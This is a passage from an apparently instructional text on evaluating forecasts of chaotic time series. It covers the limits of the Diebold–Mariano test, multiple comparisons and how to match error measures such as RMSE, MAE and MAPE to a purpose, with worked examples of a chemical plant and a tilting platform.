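A weak benchmark can make the test less reliable. Coroneo and Iacone show that the test loses power when the loss differences are strongly correlated over time, and that if the correlation is strong enough, it also finds differences between equally accurate forecasts. Such correlation can easily arise when one of the forecasts is naive. In their example, a simple model of euro-area inflation was more accurate at short horizons than a constant forecast of 2 percent, but the test could not confirm it. A good forecast may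 therefore be harder to distinguish from a poor benchmark than from a competitor that is nearly as good.

When a chaotic series has many samples per cycle, the error of the mean forecast changes slowly, so hundreds of loss differences may cover only a few independent episodes. Plotting the loss differences over time will usually reveal this.

One also should not apply the test to all horizons of a single fixed-origin forecast together, because the expected loss difference changes as the horizon grows. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu found that the standard test becomes too conservative and can lose power when the expected difference varies over time.

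Testing many pairs of models at many horizons will also produce some significant results by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so at the 5% level, testing five horizons would require a p-value below 0.01 for each. With a dozen forecasts, few real differences would meet that threshold. This is one more reason to name a main horizon as well as a main measure.

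A non-significant result does not show that two forecasts are equally good. If a company must choose between two that cost the same, the one with the lower error on the main measure is still the better choice.

### A positive series with proportional costs

Suppose a chemical plant's daily output varies chaotically between 100 and 150 tonnes. Under its contract, the plant pays a fixed penalty for each percentage point of error in its next-day forecast, and 40 days of data are available for testing.

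The penalty is the absolute percentage error, so the main measure is MAPE. Zero tonnes is a meaningful zero, and the largest output is only 1.5 times the smallest, so no single day can dominate the score. The forecast horizon is one day. If output is 100 + 50x, where x follows the logistic map, the benchmarks have the following long-run scores.

| Forecast | MAPE | Weighted MAPE | RMSE, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
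| Constant 120 | 12.8% | 13.0% | 18.4 |
| Constant 125, the mean | 13.1% | 12.7% | 17.7 |
| No change | 17.1% | 16.5% | 25.0 |

The best constant under MAPE is 120 tonnes, slightly below the mean of 125. Which of the two constants is better depends on the measure, but the difference is so small it hardly matters. The choice of benchmark matters more, because a model with a MAPE of 15 percent would beat the no-change forecast but still cost the plant more in penalties than forecasting 120 tonnes every day.

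With 40 days of data, the plant can apply the corrected Diebold–Mariano test to the daily percentage errors. It pays for these errors, and none of them is extreme.

### A series that crosses zero, with costly large misses

Suppose a floating platform tilts chaotically between −10 and 10 degrees. A control system shifts ballast to cancel the forecast tilt, and wear on the equipment rises with the square of the remaining tilt.

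When ballast is moved to offset the forecast tilt, the remaining tilt is the forecast error, so the main measure is RMSE and the target is the mean of the predictive distribution. MAPE and symmetric MAPE are unsuitable because the series crosses zero. The forecast horizon is the fixed time it takes to move the ballast.

Suppose a model's forecasts at this horizon are exactly right 40 percent of the time and otherwise unrelated to the actual tilt, as in the earlier mixture example. If the tilt is 20(x − 0.5) degrees and x again follows the logistic map, the long-run scores are as follows.

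| Forecast | RMSE, degrees | MAE, degrees |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own value | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| The model damped toward zero | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Constant 0 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

The model has the lowest MAE, but using it directly would cause more wear than leaving the ballast alone. Its U2 of 0.77 would not show this, because U2 compares the model with the no-change forecast, which has an RMSE of 10 degrees. The damped version is the right choice here, with the damping estimated from the training data.

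If the loss were proportional to the size of the remaining tilt, the undamped model would be best, even though the data and the forecasts would be the same, so no amount of testing could settle the choice unless we knew the loss.

### Matching measures to purposes

The table lists a main measure for each purpose and a second one to report with it. The last column gives the most likely reason for any difference in how the two measures rank the models.

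| Purpose | Main measure | Second measure | Likely reason for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid large misses | RMSE | MAE | A few large errors, or one model's forecasts are smoother |
| Keep the total size of errors low | MAE | RMSE | The same |
| Keep percentage errors low, with values far from zero | MAPE | Weighted MAPE | Errors at the lowest values, or forecasts that are too low |
| Compare errors with the average level of a positive series that comes near zero | Weighted MAPE | RMSE | A few large errors |
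| Show skill over simple forecasts | U2 at the same horizon | RMSE divided by that of the mean forecast | None on a single test, but the two may give different impressions of skill |
| Compare series in different units | MASE | Average rank | A few series with very large errors |
| Find how long forecasts stay usable | Valid prediction time | RMSE at each horizon | The threshold, or a few origins with fast error growth |
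| Reproduce long-run behavior | Distribution and power spectrum | None of the five measures | Point errors do not measure this |

A short test cannot assess a model's long-run statistics. Durstewitz and colleagues report that researchers commonly simulate at least 1,000 steps from a model to do this, and often 10,000 or more.

When two measures rank two models differently, the forecaster should list both models' errors at each point and calculate how much each point adds to the gap between the models on each measure. A table or plot of these loss differences is better than a plot of the forecasts over the series. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that when forecasts are plotted over the series, readers judge the horizontal distance between the curves, so a forecast that merely lags behind the series looks accurate.

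Leaving out the most influential point then shows how much the ranking depends on it. In the five-value test, only MAPE ranked the constant 0 above the constant 0.5. Without step 13, the constant 0.5 has the lower MAPE too, at 84 percent against 100 percent. This doesn't justify deleting the point from the published score.

The next step depends on what the data point is. If it is a recording error, the forecaster should correct it for all models. If it is a harmless near-zero value that matters only because MAPE divides by it, MAPE was the wrong measure. If it is the storm or outbreak that the forecast was meant to catch, a model that missed it has failed at its main task, whatever its average error on the other days.

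When no single point explains the reversal and the gap builds up steadily over the whole test, the models probably forecast different features of the predictive distribution, such as the mean and the median. Adjusting both sets of forecasts to the same target before scoring them again, as in the blurring test for weather models, removes that difference.

In either case, the forecaster should report both results, starting with the measure chosen in advance, and state which cases caused the difference. With a dozen test values, the forecaster should also list the individual errors in a small table so that readers can calculate any other measure.
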